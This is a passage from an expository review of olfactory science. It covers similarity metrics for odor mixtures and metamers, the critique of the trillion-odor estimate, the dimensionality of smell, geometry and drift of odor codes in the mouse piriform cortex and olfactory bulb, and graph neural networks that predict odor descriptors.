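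Their second model adds up the ingredients and treats each mixture as a single vector. The distance between mixtures U and V is the angle between their vectors:

θ(U, V) = arccos( U·V / (‖U‖ ‖V‖) )

The mixture of p and q becomes (1, 1). Its angle with itself is 0, as it should be, and its angle with p is 45°, or 0.79 radians. Its angle with s is also 0, so the model predicts that the mixture smells the same as s, although they share no molecules.

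With all 1,433 properties, the angle correlated with rated similarity at −0.76 (negative because a larger angle means less similarity). Excluding comparisons of a mixture with itself, which are easy to get right, weakened the correlation to −0.49. The researchers then used half of the ratings from a second experiment to find a smaller set of properties that worked better. They settled on 21, which gave a correlation of −0.85 on the other half.

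That figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because both halves involved the same 13 mixtures and a few of the comparisons were again between identical ones. When Snitz and colleagues applied the 21 properties to the first experiment and compared only mixtures with no ingredients in common, the correlation was −0.52, barely better than with all 1,433 properties. For pairs of single molecules it was −0.50. The 21 properties, one of which is the number of thioester groups, are therefore useful for prediction, but there is little reason to think they are the basic qualities of smell.

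The success of the summed vector suggests that people perceive a mixture largely as a whole. Snitz and colleagues cite findings that people can identify at most about four ingredients of equal strength, even after training. People therefore apparently can't match the idealized decoders that recover ten ingredients from receptor activity.

The model also predicted that two mixtures should smell more alike as each gains more ingredients from across the range of odors, even if they share none, because both sums approach the same average direction. With around 30 ingredients each, they should smell nearly the same. The researchers confirmed this and called the common smell "olfactory white", after the white light that results from mixing many colors.

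### Thresholds and metamers

The first version of the model ignored differences in strength between the ingredients of natural odors. In *A measure of smell enables the creation of olfactory metamers*, Ravia, Snitz and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate how strong each molecule smelled and used the ratings to weight the sum. For example, if p is faint and gets a weight of 0.2, the mixture of p and q becomes (0.2, 1), and its angle with s grows from 0° to 34°.

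Ravia and colleagues fitted the weighting to one set of 14 mixtures and tested it on 14 new ones made from different molecules. The correlation with rated similarity was −0.76, which accounts for 58% of the variation in the ratings. Without identical pairs, it was −0.69, compared with −0.38 for the unweighted model on the same pairs. This is a better test than the one that produced the earlier −0.85, because the molecules were new.

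They also tested the examples Bell had used in 1914: violets, roses and asafetida, a foul-smelling resin. A perfumer supplied a formula for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model predicted a similarity of 0.75 for violet and rose, 0.26 for rose and asafetida, and 0.32 for violet and asafetida. People's average ratings were 0.79, 0.21 and 0.24. The researchers concluded that they had met Bell's challenge, but because two of the smells are pleasant and one is foul, a measure of pleasantness alone might have done nearly as well.

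Discrimination tests are more demanding. In a triangle test, a person sniffs three jars, two of which hold the same mixture, and picks the odd one out. Guessing gives 33% correct, and by convention a difference counts as just noticeable when people reach about 42%. In triangle data from an earlier study, people reached this level at an angle of 0.051 radians, or about 3°. In Ravia and colleagues' own triangle tests, the threshold was just under 0.025 radians. The team then ran 12,000 trials in which 30 people judged whether two jars were the same or different, with concentrations varied so that strength would not reveal the answer. Individual thresholds ranged from 0.0125 to 0.15 radians.

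Researchers can use a measure with a threshold to construct metamers, which are physically different inputs that a perceiver cannot tell apart. Color screens depend on metamers because a mix of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light. Researchers also make metamers for neural networks. In 2014, *Quality-space theory in olfaction* noted that nobody had yet identified two mixtures of different molecules that smelled the same.

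Ravia and colleagues made 40 pairs of mixtures with no ingredients in common, eight pairs at each of five angles from 0.0125 to 0.2 radians. In 8,000 same-or-different trials, people could not distinguish three of the pairs, all at 0.025 or 0.05 radians. A few of 40 pairs might look indistinguishable by luck, but when the researchers retested one of these three on 24 people, who each judged it 32 times, only three people could tell the mixtures apart, and only barely.

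A small angle makes a match more likely, but the measure is much less reliable at finding metamers than these successes suggest. People could distinguish 21 of the 24 pairs at 0.05 radians or less. They should have done worse at 0.0125 radians than at 0.025 but did not, and the researchers have no explanation.

A metamer nevertheless gives information that no descriptor can. Two people who both call an odor "spicy" may have different smells in mind. But if someone repeatedly fails to distinguish two mixtures, the difference between the mixtures has been lost somewhere between that person's nose and their judgment. Someone else might still distinguish them, because people differ in about 30% of their odor receptors, according to Ravia and colleagues.

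### When a small change transforms a smell

Kumari and colleagues object that the angle measure assumes that molecules with similar structures smell similar. Chemists know many exceptions, called activity cliffs. Sajan and colleagues show that adding a single methyl group (one carbon and three hydrogen atoms) to a molecule left its smell unchanged in some cases and eliminated it in others. Molecules with different structures can also smell similar. Monell Center's *A Step Closer to Digitizing the Sense of Smell* reports that a network trained on odor descriptors identified dozens of such pairs.

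As a comparison for their metamer, Ravia and colleagues tested two forms of carvone whose molecules are mirror images of each other, and 18 of 24 people could tell them apart. Only one person could tell apart the two forms of camphor, which are also mirror images. Mirror-image molecules have the same atoms at the same distances from one another, so a measure based only on atoms and distances would predict no difference in smell within either pair.

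One remedy is to learn the measure from people's judgments. Kumari and colleagues propose asking, "Does molecule A smell more like B or C?" This is easier to answer consistently than a request for a number. Their simpler learned measure replaces the ordinary squared distance between two molecules x and y with

d(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)

Training adjusts the table M until, for as many triplets as possible, the more similar pair has the smaller distance. Suppose one pair of molecules differs by 0.1 on the first property and another pair by 0.5 on the second. Their unweighted squared distances are 0.01 and 0.25. If M gives the first property a weight of 100 and the second a weight of 1, these become 1 and 0.25, so the smaller structural difference now counts for more.

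But M applies the same weights everywhere, so it cannot make a methyl group matter a lot in one molecule and not at all in another. Kumari and colleagues' second measure can, because it passes each molecule through a neural network before computing the distance, and the network can stretch some regions of the space more than others. On molecules left out of training, both learned measures ordered triplets more accurately than the plain angle, and the network did best. It will probably still miss a cliff unlike any in its training data.

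Kumari and colleagues computed their triplets from ratings on 20 descriptors instead of asking people to judge triplets directly. The learned measures therefore have the limits of that list, and the results do not yet show what triplet judgments can do. A version of the network agreed with triplets derived from experts' descriptors 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarity also depends on concentration as well as molecular structure. In the same ratings, weak acetaldehyde was more like benzaldehyde, a different molecule, than like strong acetaldehyde.

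### How 260 comparisons became a trillion odors

Ravia and colleagues reused triangle data that Bushdid, Magnasco and colleagues had collected for a different purpose, to replace the folk estimate that people can distinguish 10,000 odors. For *Humans can Discriminate more than one Trillion Olfactory Stimuli* (2014), Bushdid's team made mixtures of 10, 20 or 30 molecules from a stock of 128, and 26 people performed triangle tests on 260 pairs of mixtures. For 148 pairs, significantly more people chose the right jar than would by guessing.

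Getting from 148 pairs to a trillion odors took geometry. Bushdid and colleagues defined the distance between two mixtures as the number of ingredients they do not share. For mixtures of 30, they estimated that most people could tell two apart if they shared less than about 51% of their ingredients. They then pictured the set of all possible mixtures as a space and asked how many regions of that width would fit into it. There are 1.54 × 10²⁹ possible mixtures of 30, and each region takes up about 9 × 10¹⁶ of them:

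1.54 × 10²⁹ / 8.95 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 1.72 × 10¹²

The calculation counts every region as a different smell. But Meister (2015) pointed out in *On the dimensionality of odor space* that the experiment could show at most that neighboring regions smell different. Regions farther apart might smell the same. Similarly, when coins are packed together on a table, three colors are enough to make every coin differ from all the coins it touches, however many coins there are.

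Meister applied the method to cases where the answer is known. One was an imaginary microbe that finds each molecule either attractive (+1) or repellent (−1), adds up the values in a mixture, and has only three responses: "yum", "yuck" and "meh". The method estimates that it can distinguish about 900 billion odors. For a model of human color vision with a million distinguishable colors, the method gives more than 10²⁷.

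Meister also showed that the original data fit a model in which every smell is a point on a circle, mixtures are averages, and perception is noisy. In that model people can distinguish only 10 odors. The experiment could not rule out this number, although nobody believes it is the real one.

Gerkin and Castro found a separate fault in the statistics. Bushdid and colleagues set their threshold at the overlap where half of the pairs were *significantly* distinguishable. Significance depends on the amount of data, because with more tests even a slight advantage over guessing becomes significant. With 5 pairs of each type instead of 20, the same analysis gives about 4,500 odors. With 185 pairs and no change in people's performance, it gives all 10²⁹. A stricter significance level lowers the estimate to about 9,000.

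More data would not fix either fault. The estimate would keep rising with the number of tests until every possible mixture counted as distinguishable. The calculation would also still require smells to keep changing in all 128 directions of the space of mixtures, which the experiment did not establish. The original team later accepted that they had assumed a high-dimensional odor space, but argued that 25 dimensions would be enough to support their result, so that part of the dispute depends on how many dimensions smell has.

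### How many dimensions smell has

The dimension of a perceptual space is the number of independent quantities needed to specify what someone perceives. Color has three dimensions, because people can match any color by adjusting three lights. For smell, the roughly 400 receptor types set an upper limit, but most estimates from perception are far lower. Meister estimates between 1 and about 20, partly because mixtures of more than 20 diverse odorants tend to smell alike. *The primacy model and the structure of olfactory space* cites work in which fewer than 10 dimensions accounted for over 80% of the variance in human perceptual data.

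A sensory system can have many more receptor types than perceptual dimensions. The bacterium *E. coli* has five types of chemical receptor, but their signals combine into a single quantity that controls how it swims. Meister suggests that *E. coli* needs several types because no single one could detect all the relevant molecules. Human noses may likewise need hundreds of receptor types to pick out faint odorants from the mucus around them, even if the brain then combines the signals into far fewer dimensions.

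The low estimates also have a weakness, because a dimension can explain little of the variance and still help people tell odors apart. Suppose that pleasantness ranges over 100 units and ten other independent qualities range over 10 units each. Variance grows with the square of the range, so pleasantness accounts for about 91% of the total, and an analyst might conclude that smell has one dimension. But if people can notice a difference of 2 units, each minor quality has five distinguishable levels, and the ten together allow nearly ten million combinations. *Categorical Dimensions of Human Odor Descriptor Space* therefore calls for discrimination tests to check dimensions derived from descriptors. Its own analysis uses only 144 odors, and a sample that small may not vary along some dimensions.

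Ravia and colleagues argue that the existence of metamers, mixtures with no common ingredients that people cannot tell apart, suggests that smell has few dimensions. The more dimensions in which two mixtures could differ, the less likely they are to match by chance. However, three matches found with the help of a model are not enough to estimate how few dimensions there are.

Meister proposed a more direct experiment. Mix 20 odors at half strength, then raise or lower some of them slightly and find out how large a change people need before they notice it. To a first approximation, the noticeability of a small change x is

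d = xᵀ S x

where x lists the change in each odor and S is a symmetric 20-by-20 table of sensitivities. S has 210 unknown entries, so the experimenter must measure thresholds in 210 directions. If people are sensitive to only a few independent combinations of the odors, S will have only a few large eigenvalues, and their number is the dimension of smell near that mixture. If all 20 are of similar size, the dimension is probably higher than 20. The experiment would be laborious, but participants would only have to say whether two jars smell the same.

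## Neural recordings: odor codes compared across brains and across weeks

In 2009 Stettler and Axel found that each odor activates a scattered group of neurons in the piriform cortex, with no visible map. In the visual cortex, though, neighboring neurons respond to neighboring parts of the scene, so an experimenter can often guess what a neuron responds to from its location. In *Structure and flexibility in cortical representations of odor space* (2020), Pashkovski, Iurilli and colleagues reported the same scatter in the piriform cortex of awake mice. Neurons that preferred different odors were thoroughly mixed, and nearby neurons responded no more alike than distant ones.

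An experimenter who can't rely on position can still compare the distances between odors in two brains, or in one brain at two times.

### Three sets of 22 odors

Pashkovski and colleagues started from 2,584 molecules common in flavors and perfumes, each described by 3,705 chemical properties, and picked three sets of 22 odors. An algorithm chose a "global" set of molecules that were as different from one another as possible, and a "clustered" set of six groups of similar molecules. The third set, "tiled", varied step by step in the number of carbon atoms in the molecule's chain and in its functional group, the small cluster of atoms that makes a molecule a ketone, an ester, an aldehyde or an acid.

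The researchers gave piriform neurons a protein that glows when the neuron is active, then filmed them through a microscope in three mice per set. The mice were awake but partly immobilized, and a pump drew air through their noses at a fixed rate so that differences in sniffing could not affect the results. The researchers filmed layer 2 of the cortex, which gets much of its input directly from the olfactory bulb, and layer 3, which depends more on connections within the cortex.

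The analysis was a form of RSA that compared chemical distances with neural distances across the 231 pairs of odors in each set.

| Odor set | Molecules | Correlation between chemical and neural distances |
|---|---|---|
| Global | As different as possible | 0.22 |
| Clustered | Six groups of similar molecules | 0.48 |
| Tiled | Chain length and functional group varied in steps | 0.37 |

Chemistry thus accounts for about 23% of the variation in neural distances in the clustered set, but only about 5% in the global set. Part of the gap may arise because the algorithm chose molecules for the global set that are all far apart, so their chemical distances vary less, which weakens the correlation. Whatever the reason, chemistry is little help in predicting how the cortex arranges the odors of chemically dissimilar molecules.

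Even among related odors, similarity in the cortex differed from chemical similarity. In the tiled set, layer 3 represented ketones and esters as more alike than their chemical properties would suggest, and ketones and acids as less alike. Some of the mismatch came from giving all 3,705 properties equal weight. When the researchers selected the properties that best predicted neural distances for one set of odors, those properties usually improved predictions for the other sets too.

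### Recognizing an odor in another mouse

Pashkovski and colleagues next tested whether the arrangement is the same in different animals. They described each odor by a list of its distances to the other 21 odors in the set. They computed the distances from 50 randomly chosen neurons per mouse, so the neurons were not matched between mice. A classifier was trained on the lists from two mice, then tested on matching each list from a third mouse to its odor. It was more accurate than when the odor labels were shuffled, and more accurate with layer 3 than with layer 2.

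The classifier had seen all 22 odors in the first two mice, so the result shows that the geometry carries over to a new mouse but doesn't test whether a new odor can be placed. Comparing two lists entry by entry also requires that the other 21 odors already be matched. This makes the task much easier than matching two brains from unlabeled distances alone, where more than one matching can fit if the arrangement is symmetric.

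Experience can change the geometry. Pashkovski and colleagues exposed mice to a blend of two short-chain aldehydes and two short-chain ketones several times a day for two weeks, with no reward or task. Afterwards, the layer 3 patterns for the individual aldehydes and ketones were more alike than in mice that had never smelled the blend. Similarity did not change significantly for two pairings that were not in the blend, such as short-chain esters with short-chain acids. Laboratory mice lead very similar lives, so the patterns of three of them may match more closely than those of three animals with different histories.

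Pashkovski and colleagues also point out that distances might explain why lemon smells like orange, but can't explain why lemon smells like lemon. They suggest that the brain orients its geometry using fixed reference points, as a hiker orients a paper map with a compass. These could be receptors or circuits that have the same meaning in every animal from birth, or odors that every young mouse encounters, such as that of its mother's milk. Such reference points would provide outside information to distinguish between two otherwise identical arrangements.

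### What the cortex does to its input

The agreement between mice might come entirely from the nose. Genes largely determine what each receptor responds to, and random wiring roughly preserves the distances between activity patterns, so the geometry in the cortex could be similar across mice because the geometry in the olfactory bulb is.

To find out, Pashkovski and colleagues also recorded the input to the cortex. They put the glowing protein into the bulb's output neurons and filmed the ends of their fibers inside the piriform cortex while six mice smelled the tiled odors. The odors were arranged mainly by chain length in the bulb's signals and mainly by functional group in layer 3. Some relationships were reversed. Short-chain aldehydes and esters were more alike than their long-chain versions in the bulb's signals, but less alike in layer 3.

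A decoder was better at telling which of the 22 odors the mouse was smelling when it used signals from the bulb rather than the cortex. Signals from the cortex were better on average for grouping related odors, and those from layer 3 were best.

The researchers then simulated a cortex of 100,000 neurons, each randomly connected to 1,000 bulb units whose activity resembled the recorded signals. As the theory of random projections predicts, the simulated cortex kept the relationships between odors found in its input. It did not reproduce the rearrangement in layer 3. Random wiring may still explain part of the result, because many of the relationships in the real cortex matched those in the bulb.

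The dense connections among piriform neurons are the obvious candidate for the rest. Pashkovski and colleagues silenced these connections by making the neurons produce part of the tetanus toxin, which stops a neuron from sending signals but not from receiving them. The odor relationships in the cortex then became more like those in the bulb. The reversal between short and long chains disappeared, and so did the cortex's usual separation of the acids from one another.

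This is good evidence that the cortex actively reshapes its input, although the toxin had more than one effect. Piriform neurons normally recruit inhibition, so silencing them made their neighbors respond to more odors. They also send signals to the bulb and other brain areas, which may send signals back. The experiment shows that the rearrangement needs the output of piriform neurons, but not which connections are responsible.

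Finally, the team asked which stage best matched what mice perceive. They judged how similar two odors seemed to a mouse by its sniffing. A mouse sniffs at a new odor, loses interest after a few presentations, and starts sniffing again if the next odor seems different. After heptanal, for example, mice showed little new interest in octanal, which has one more carbon atom. After octanal, they showed more interest in butanal, which has four fewer. Across 26 pairs of odors and 122 mice, this measure matched distances in layer 3 better than distances in layer 2 or in the bulb. The match was particularly clear for the pairs whose relationships the cortex had reversed. This is a correlation, so another brain area with a similar geometry could be guiding the mice.

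### Order in the wiring

The belief that the wiring is random rested on tracings of only dozens of individual neurons from the bulb to the cortex. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *High-throughput sequencing of single neuron projections reveals spatial organization*, traced 5,309 neurons from the mouse bulb and 30,433 from the piriform cortex. They used a virus to give each neuron its own RNA sequence, or barcode, which spreads along the neuron's fibers. They cut the target areas into thin slices and read the barcodes in each. If the same barcode turned up in two places, the same neuron reached both.

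Olfactory bulb neurons that reached the front of the piriform cortex tended also to reach the anterior olfactory nucleus, another part of the olfactory cortex. Those that reached the back tended also to reach the cortical amygdala and the entorhinal cortex. Piriform neurons at a given position sent fibers to the same outside areas as the bulb neurons that supplied that position, so the bulb, the piriform position and the outside area formed a triangle of connections.

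These trends were almost perfectly regular when averaged over thousands of neurons. For instance, the strength of the connection to the anterior olfactory nucleus had a correlation of −0.99 with how far back in the piriform cortex the neurons reached. Individual neurons followed the pattern much more loosely, with a correlation of 0.39 between reaching the rear piriform cortex and reaching the entorhinal cortex.

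A neuron's position in the piriform cortex therefore helps predict where it sends its signals. Chen and colleagues traced fibers without recording responses to odors, so they did not find an odor map. They also found differences between neurons from the upper and lower parts of the bulb, which could give different regions of the cortex somewhat different inputs. But a piriform neuron at any position could still sample its glomeruli more or less at random.

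Comparing the two halves of the brain gives further evidence of order. As the theory section described, many neurons in the olfactory cortex respond alike to an odor in either nostril. *Bilateral Alignment of Receptive Fields in the Olfactory Cortex* reports this from recordings of 1,316 neurons in seven mice, which smelled 15 odors through a mask that served one nostril at a time. Responses to the opposite nostril were much too strong to be explained by odor leaking across the mask. Tests showed that at most about a tenth of the odor leaked, and diluting an odor tenfold weakened the neurons' responses six- to sevenfold. In the piriform cortex, responses to the opposite nostril were as strong as responses to the nostril on the neuron's own side.

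Purely random connections between the two halves of the brain would not produce this match. In the model that *Bilateral Alignment of Receptive Fields in the Olfactory Cortex* fits to the recordings, about 42% of the input from the other side comes through connections shaped by shared activity, and the rest comes through random connections. Fits to individual mice put this share between 10% and 35%. The match is incomplete, since a decoder could still identify which nostril had received the odor.

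In that model, the wiring from bulb to cortex is random, and Chen and colleagues' results are also consistent with considerable randomness there. The evidence for order is strongest in the connections among cortical neurons and the routes their signals take.

### The same neurons a month later

In the piriform cortex, recording the same neurons a month apart is little help in comparing a brain's odor codes, even though it provides a neuron-by-neuron match that two brains, or two SAEs trained from different random starts, don't have. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, cemented fine electrodes to the skulls of six mice and followed 379 neurons for 32 days. Every eight days, the mice smelled a panel of four or eight odors, seven times each.

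The neurons' responses changed steadily. Neurons that had responded to an odor stopped doing so and others started, and only 2.8% of the neurons kept stable responses to the whole panel of odors. Within a single day, a neuron's responses to an odor in one set of trials accounted for 94% of the variation in the rest. This fell to 52% after eight days and 8% after 32 days. The pattern for a given odor rotated by roughly 1.3° a day toward 90°, where two patterns have nothing in common.

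This is representational drift, a gradual change in which neurons respond to an input while the input and the behavior stay the same. As a result, a fixed decoder loses accuracy. When a classifier used only the first 200 milliseconds of activity after the first sniff, its accuracy fell from 74% on the first day to 33% on day 32, where guessing gives 25%. Neither using a longer stretch of activity nor training on several earlier days together prevented the decline. However, a classifier trained and tested on the same day did nearly as well at the end as at the beginning, so the odors were still easy to tell apart from the neural activity.

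Schoonover and colleagues checked whether the electrodes had lost track of the neurons by comparing the shapes of the electrical spikes, which differ from neuron to neuron. The typical neuron's spike shape on the first day had a correlation of 0.97 with its shape on the last day, compared with 0.31 between different neurons. An experiment with familiar odors gives even stronger evidence that the electrodes had not lost track. Patterns for odors that the mice smelled every day turned by 0.4° a day, while patterns for unfamiliar odors in the same neurons and sessions turned by 0.9°. Confusing one neuron with another would have affected both sets of odors equally.

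The benefit of familiarity disappeared once the daily exposure stopped, and the neural patterns for familiar and unfamiliar odors then drifted at the same rate. Making an odor important didn't slow the drift either. When Schoonover and colleagues paired one odor with a foot shock, the mice kept retreating from it throughout the experiment, but its pattern drifted about as fast as those of neutral odors.

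A mouse can keep fearing an odor even as the odor's representation in the piriform cortex changes. One possible explanation is that the areas that receive the piriform cortex's signals keep adjusting to the changes, which would be easiest for odors the animal meets often. Alternatively, the memory may depend on a different pathway out of the olfactory bulb. Schoonover and colleagues question whether the piriform cortex is where the brain ultimately determines an odor's identity.

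Morales, Muñoz and Tu (2024), in *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex*, offer an explanation for the drift itself. In their simulated cortex, the strength J of each connection changes over days according to

dJ/dt = ω(μ − J) + σJξ

The first term pulls the connection back toward an average strength μ. The second adds random noise ξ, which affects strong connections more than weak ones, while ω and σ set the size of the two effects. A separate, much faster learning rule applies while an odor is present. The noise alone made odor patterns drift by 1.3° a day, the same as in the mice, and frequent exposure slowed the drift because learning counteracted the noise. By another measure, the simulation drifted too little. After 32 days, earlier responses still accounted for 35% of the variation in later ones, compared with 8% in the mice. Morales and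 colleagues show that random changes in connections could cause drift roughly like that in the mice, but confirming that they do would require recordings of real connections.

### Rotation or rearrangement

Drift can leave the geometry intact or destroy it, and a fixed decoder fails in both cases. Take two neurons and two odors, a and b, with negative numbers for activity below the resting level:

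| | Day 1 | Day 32, rotated | Day 32, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Response to b | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Angle between a and b | 53° | 53° | 90° |

Suppose a decoder subtracts neuron 2's response from neuron 1's and reports odor a if the result is positive and odor b otherwise. On day 1 the results are 1 for a and −0.2 for b, so it reports both odors correctly. After the rotation the results are −1 and −1.4, so it reports b for both. After the rearrangement they are −1 and 1, so it reports b for a and a for b.

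A rotation is easier to correct than a rearrangement. An observer can use a few known odors to work out how the patterns have rotated, and the same correction will then work for related odors. After a rearrangement, what the observer learns about one odor may not help with the next.

Schoonover and colleagues tested which of these had happened. For each test day they made a table C of the correlations between the patterns for different odors. They then compared the tables from two days, s and t:

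D(s, t) = √( Σᵢⱼ (Cᵢⱼ(s) − Cᵢⱼ(t))² )

D is zero if the relationships between odors have not changed. It grew with the time between the two days and approached the value the researchers got by shuffling the odor labels, so the geometry was not conserved. The calculation compares odors within each day, so it doesn't depend on following the same neurons.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for drift. The growth of D over time was statistically significant but modest (a correlation of 0.4), and a panel of four odors has only six pairs. The odors were also chosen to be diverse, and chemistry is a poor predictor of how the cortex arranges diverse odors. Still, D was smaller for neighboring test days than for distant ones. Without real structure in the tables, it would have been equally large for both, so the tables evidently had some structure that faded over time.

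### Drift in the olfactory bulb

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds*, got a different result one step earlier in the pathway. They reanalyzed films of mitral cells, the bulb's main output neurons, in mice that smelled the same odors daily for seven to nine days.

Odor responses in the olfactory bulb also drift. The responses to two odors define a plane in the space of possible activity patterns, and this plane tilted over the week. A classifier trained to distinguish two nearly identical mixtures was right 71% of the time when its training and test data came from the same day, and 56% of the time when they were recorded six days apart. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

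Zheng and colleagues used eight mixtures of two odorants, heptanal and ethyl tiglate, in different proportions. On each day they found the line along which the responses to the eight mixtures varied most, and noted the order of the mixtures along it. The line's direction changed from day to day, but the order stayed much the same, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical order every day and 0 means no agreement. When the order did change, mostly neighboring mixtures swapped places.

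The distances were less stable than the order. The angles between the eight mixtures became more uniform over time, settling near 60°. In another group of mice, which smelled only two nearly identical mixtures, the angle between the two grew over the week, and classifiers trained and tested on the same day got better at separating them. Zheng and colleagues describe the overall change as close to a rigid rotation, with some deformation. They add that recording only some of the mitral cells may make a rigid rotation of the whole population look like deformation, so these data cannot show whether the whole population deformed.

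Their explanation is that inhibition grows unevenly across the bulb, which tilts the plane even without random noise. Mitral cells excite granule cells, which inhibit them in return, and in the model this inhibition strengthens with use. The growth is uneven because granule cells reach only nearby mitral cells. If every granule cell were connected to every mitral cell, the inhibition would reduce the overlap between two odors but leave their plane where it was.

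The cortex doesn't appear to simply inherit its drift from the bulb, or the bulb from the cortex. Drift in the bulb leveled off after about a week, while drift in the cortex was still going after a month. Daily exposure cut the rate of drift in the cortex by more than half, but frequent exposure did not slow drift in the bulb.

### Why the two results may both be right

The regions differ in what keeps their patterns stable. Schoonover and colleagues note that an odor's pattern of active glomeruli is stable for months, and mitral cells take their input directly from the glomeruli. Piriform neurons are one step further away, mix signals from many glomeruli, and have changeable connections with one another.

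The choice of odors may matter just as much. Eight mixtures of the same two ingredients form a continuous series, so neighboring mixtures produce nearly the same input. As long as the circuit responds smoothly, their patterns will stay close together however much the circuit changes. This constraint doesn't apply to the diverse odors Schoonover and colleagues used. Preserving the order of eight mixtures for nine days is also a less demanding test than preserving a whole table of correlations for 32 days.

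Pashkovski and colleagues found that the relationships between related odors were similar across mice, even though the animals were at least eight weeks old and each cortex had had weeks to drift on its own. If drift wiped out these relationships, different mice should have ended up with unrelated geometries. Something must keep restoring them, most likely the steady input from the nose. In the piriform cortex, relationships between similar odors would then stay stable while those between very different odors changed, which fits both sets of recordings. A direct test could track responses to Pashkovski and colleagues' clustered odors in the piriform cortex for a month, and to a set of very different odors in the bulb for just as long.

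### The dispute over neural maps

Barwich, Firestein and Dietrich (2025), in *Wider Than the Sky*, think that the search for fixed maps was a mistake from the start. A map is useful only to someone who reads it, and nobody believes that the brain contains an observer who does. In their account, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discoveries about the visual cortex, which began in the late 1950s, persuaded neuroscientists that the brain represents the world in spatial maps.

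Smell is their main counterexample. Each type of receptor has its own glomeruli in the bulb, so the bulb seems to contain a map. But a glomerulus does not stand for any single chemical feature, because the same receptor may respond to the size of a ring in one molecule and to a functional group in another. The layout does not follow a fixed plan either. When experimenters replaced one receptor gene with another in mice, the altered neurons' fibers formed new glomeruli in unexpected places instead of joining those of either receptor.

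Barwich and colleagues see the piriform cortex as even more changeable. They call "representational drift" a misnomer because the term treats change as a departure from a normally fixed code. They would rather describe the rules by which the system keeps changing. Receptor neurons adjust their gene activity to the odors around them, and new granule cells join the olfactory bulb throughout life, which alters the signals that reach the cortex. They compare the system to GPS, which calculates a position from the timing of satellite signals without needing a picture of the landscape.

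They overstate how much odor responses in the cortex drift. They write that daily exposure to an odor has a minimal effect on drift, but in Schoonover and colleagues' recordings it reduced the rate by more than half for as long as it continued. Their account of spatial organization is better supported. Nobody has found a map of odors across the piriform cortex, including Pashkovski and colleagues, who looked for one with modern methods.

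A map of odors need not be laid out in space. The neurons can be scattered at random while the distances between their patterns of activity are still orderly. Pashkovski and colleagues found such an order in the cortex of several mice, and it matched which odors mice treat as similar. These distances affect what the animal does even though nothing in the brain measures them. A neuron that has learned to respond to the pattern for lemon will also respond to any pattern that overlaps with it enough, such as the one for orange.

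Barwich and colleagues object that a match between neural activity and the outside world does not explain how the brain produces behavior, and most of the evidence for a shared geometry is of this kind. Changing the activity directly and watching what the animal does would provide stronger evidence, as experiments with artificial odors try to do. Schoonover and colleagues found that the relationships between very different odors faded within weeks, which also counts against a permanent arrangement of all smells.

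The two sides are closer on related odors than they seem. Barwich and colleagues accept that a population of neurons can keep working while its members change, which they call "dynamic stability". Even their comparison with GPS fits the other side's view fairly well. A GPS receiver calculates its position from its distances to satellites in known positions, much like Pashkovski and colleagues' proposal that a few fixed reference points turn a set of distances into the smell of lemon.

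## Machine-learned odor maps: what networks trained on smell data represent

The brain recordings described so far cover at most a few dozen odors each. A neural network that takes molecular structure as input can place any molecule on an odor map, including one that nobody has smelled. Researchers built the best-known network of this kind to predict odor descriptors, then found that its internal representation was also useful for tasks that don't involve words.

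### From atoms to descriptors

A graph neural network treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* (Lee, Mayhew and colleagues, 2023) describes each atom by six properties, such as its atomic number and how many hydrogen atoms it carries, and each bond by three, such as whether it is part of a ring. The network then updates the numbers representing each atom using those of its neighbors, a step called message passing.

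Ethanol and dimethyl ether show why this helps. Both contain two carbon atoms, one oxygen and six hydrogens. Ignore the hydrogens, and let carbon be 0 and oxygen 1. Adding up the atoms gives 1 for both molecules, so the totals do not distinguish them. Now let each atom add its neighbors' numbers to its own:

| Molecule | Atoms in order | Before | After one round | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
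| Ethanol | C–C–O | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Dimethyl ether | C–O–C | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

The totals now differ because the oxygen has one neighbor in ethanol and two in dimethyl ether. In the real network each atom has dozens of numbers, and training determines how neighbors affect one another. The version that Qian, Wei and colleagues (2023) describe in *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* runs two rounds of message passing, adds up the atoms, and sends the result through four more layers. The last of these produces a list z of 256 numbers, from which the network predicts 138 descriptors:

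probability of descriptor k = σ(wₖ · z + bₖ)

Here wₖ is a list of weights for the descriptor, bₖ is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1.

Researchers use the last hidden layer, z, as the odor map. Early layers mostly describe chemical structure, but the network predicts odor descriptors from z using only a weighted sum. Two molecules that are close together in z must therefore get similar predictions, however different their structures are.

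The descriptors determine only part of the map. The 138 weighted sums depend on at most 138 of the 256 dimensions, which leaves at least 118 independent directions in which a molecule's position could change without changing any prediction. Those directions might contain information about smell that no descriptor expresses, leftover chemistry, or nothing useful. Finding out which requires data other than the descriptors.

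### The principal odor map

Lee and colleagues trained their network on about 5,000 molecules from two flavor and fragrance databases, GoodScents and Leffingwell, which describe each molecule's smell with words such as "creamy" and "grassy". These words were the only training labels. The team called the network's last hidden layer the principal odor map.

The 2022 preprint *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Human Olfactory Perception* reports a correlation of 0.73 between distances in the map and distances based on the databases' descriptors. The correlation was −0.12 for a standard chemical fingerprint, which lists the small fragments a molecule contains. The network had learned from these same databases, so tests on new molecules are more informative.

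For the main test, Lee and colleagues chose 400 new molecules and trained a panel of at least 15 people to rate smells on 55 descriptors. They dropped 77 molecules, mostly because the samples were too faint or possibly contaminated. For 53% of the remaining 323, the network's prediction was closer to the panel's average than the median panelist's ratings were. The figure was 41% for a random forest, an older type of model, trained on the same data using chemical fingerprints.

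Lee and colleagues describe this as human-level performance, but the comparison favors the network in one respect, because they designed it to predict an average, whereas each panelist reported only their own experience. But the panelists could smell the samples, while the network had only their molecular structure. The network did well on "garlic" and "fishy", which usually go with sulfur compounds and amines, and worst on "musk", which covers at least five unrelated classes of molecule.

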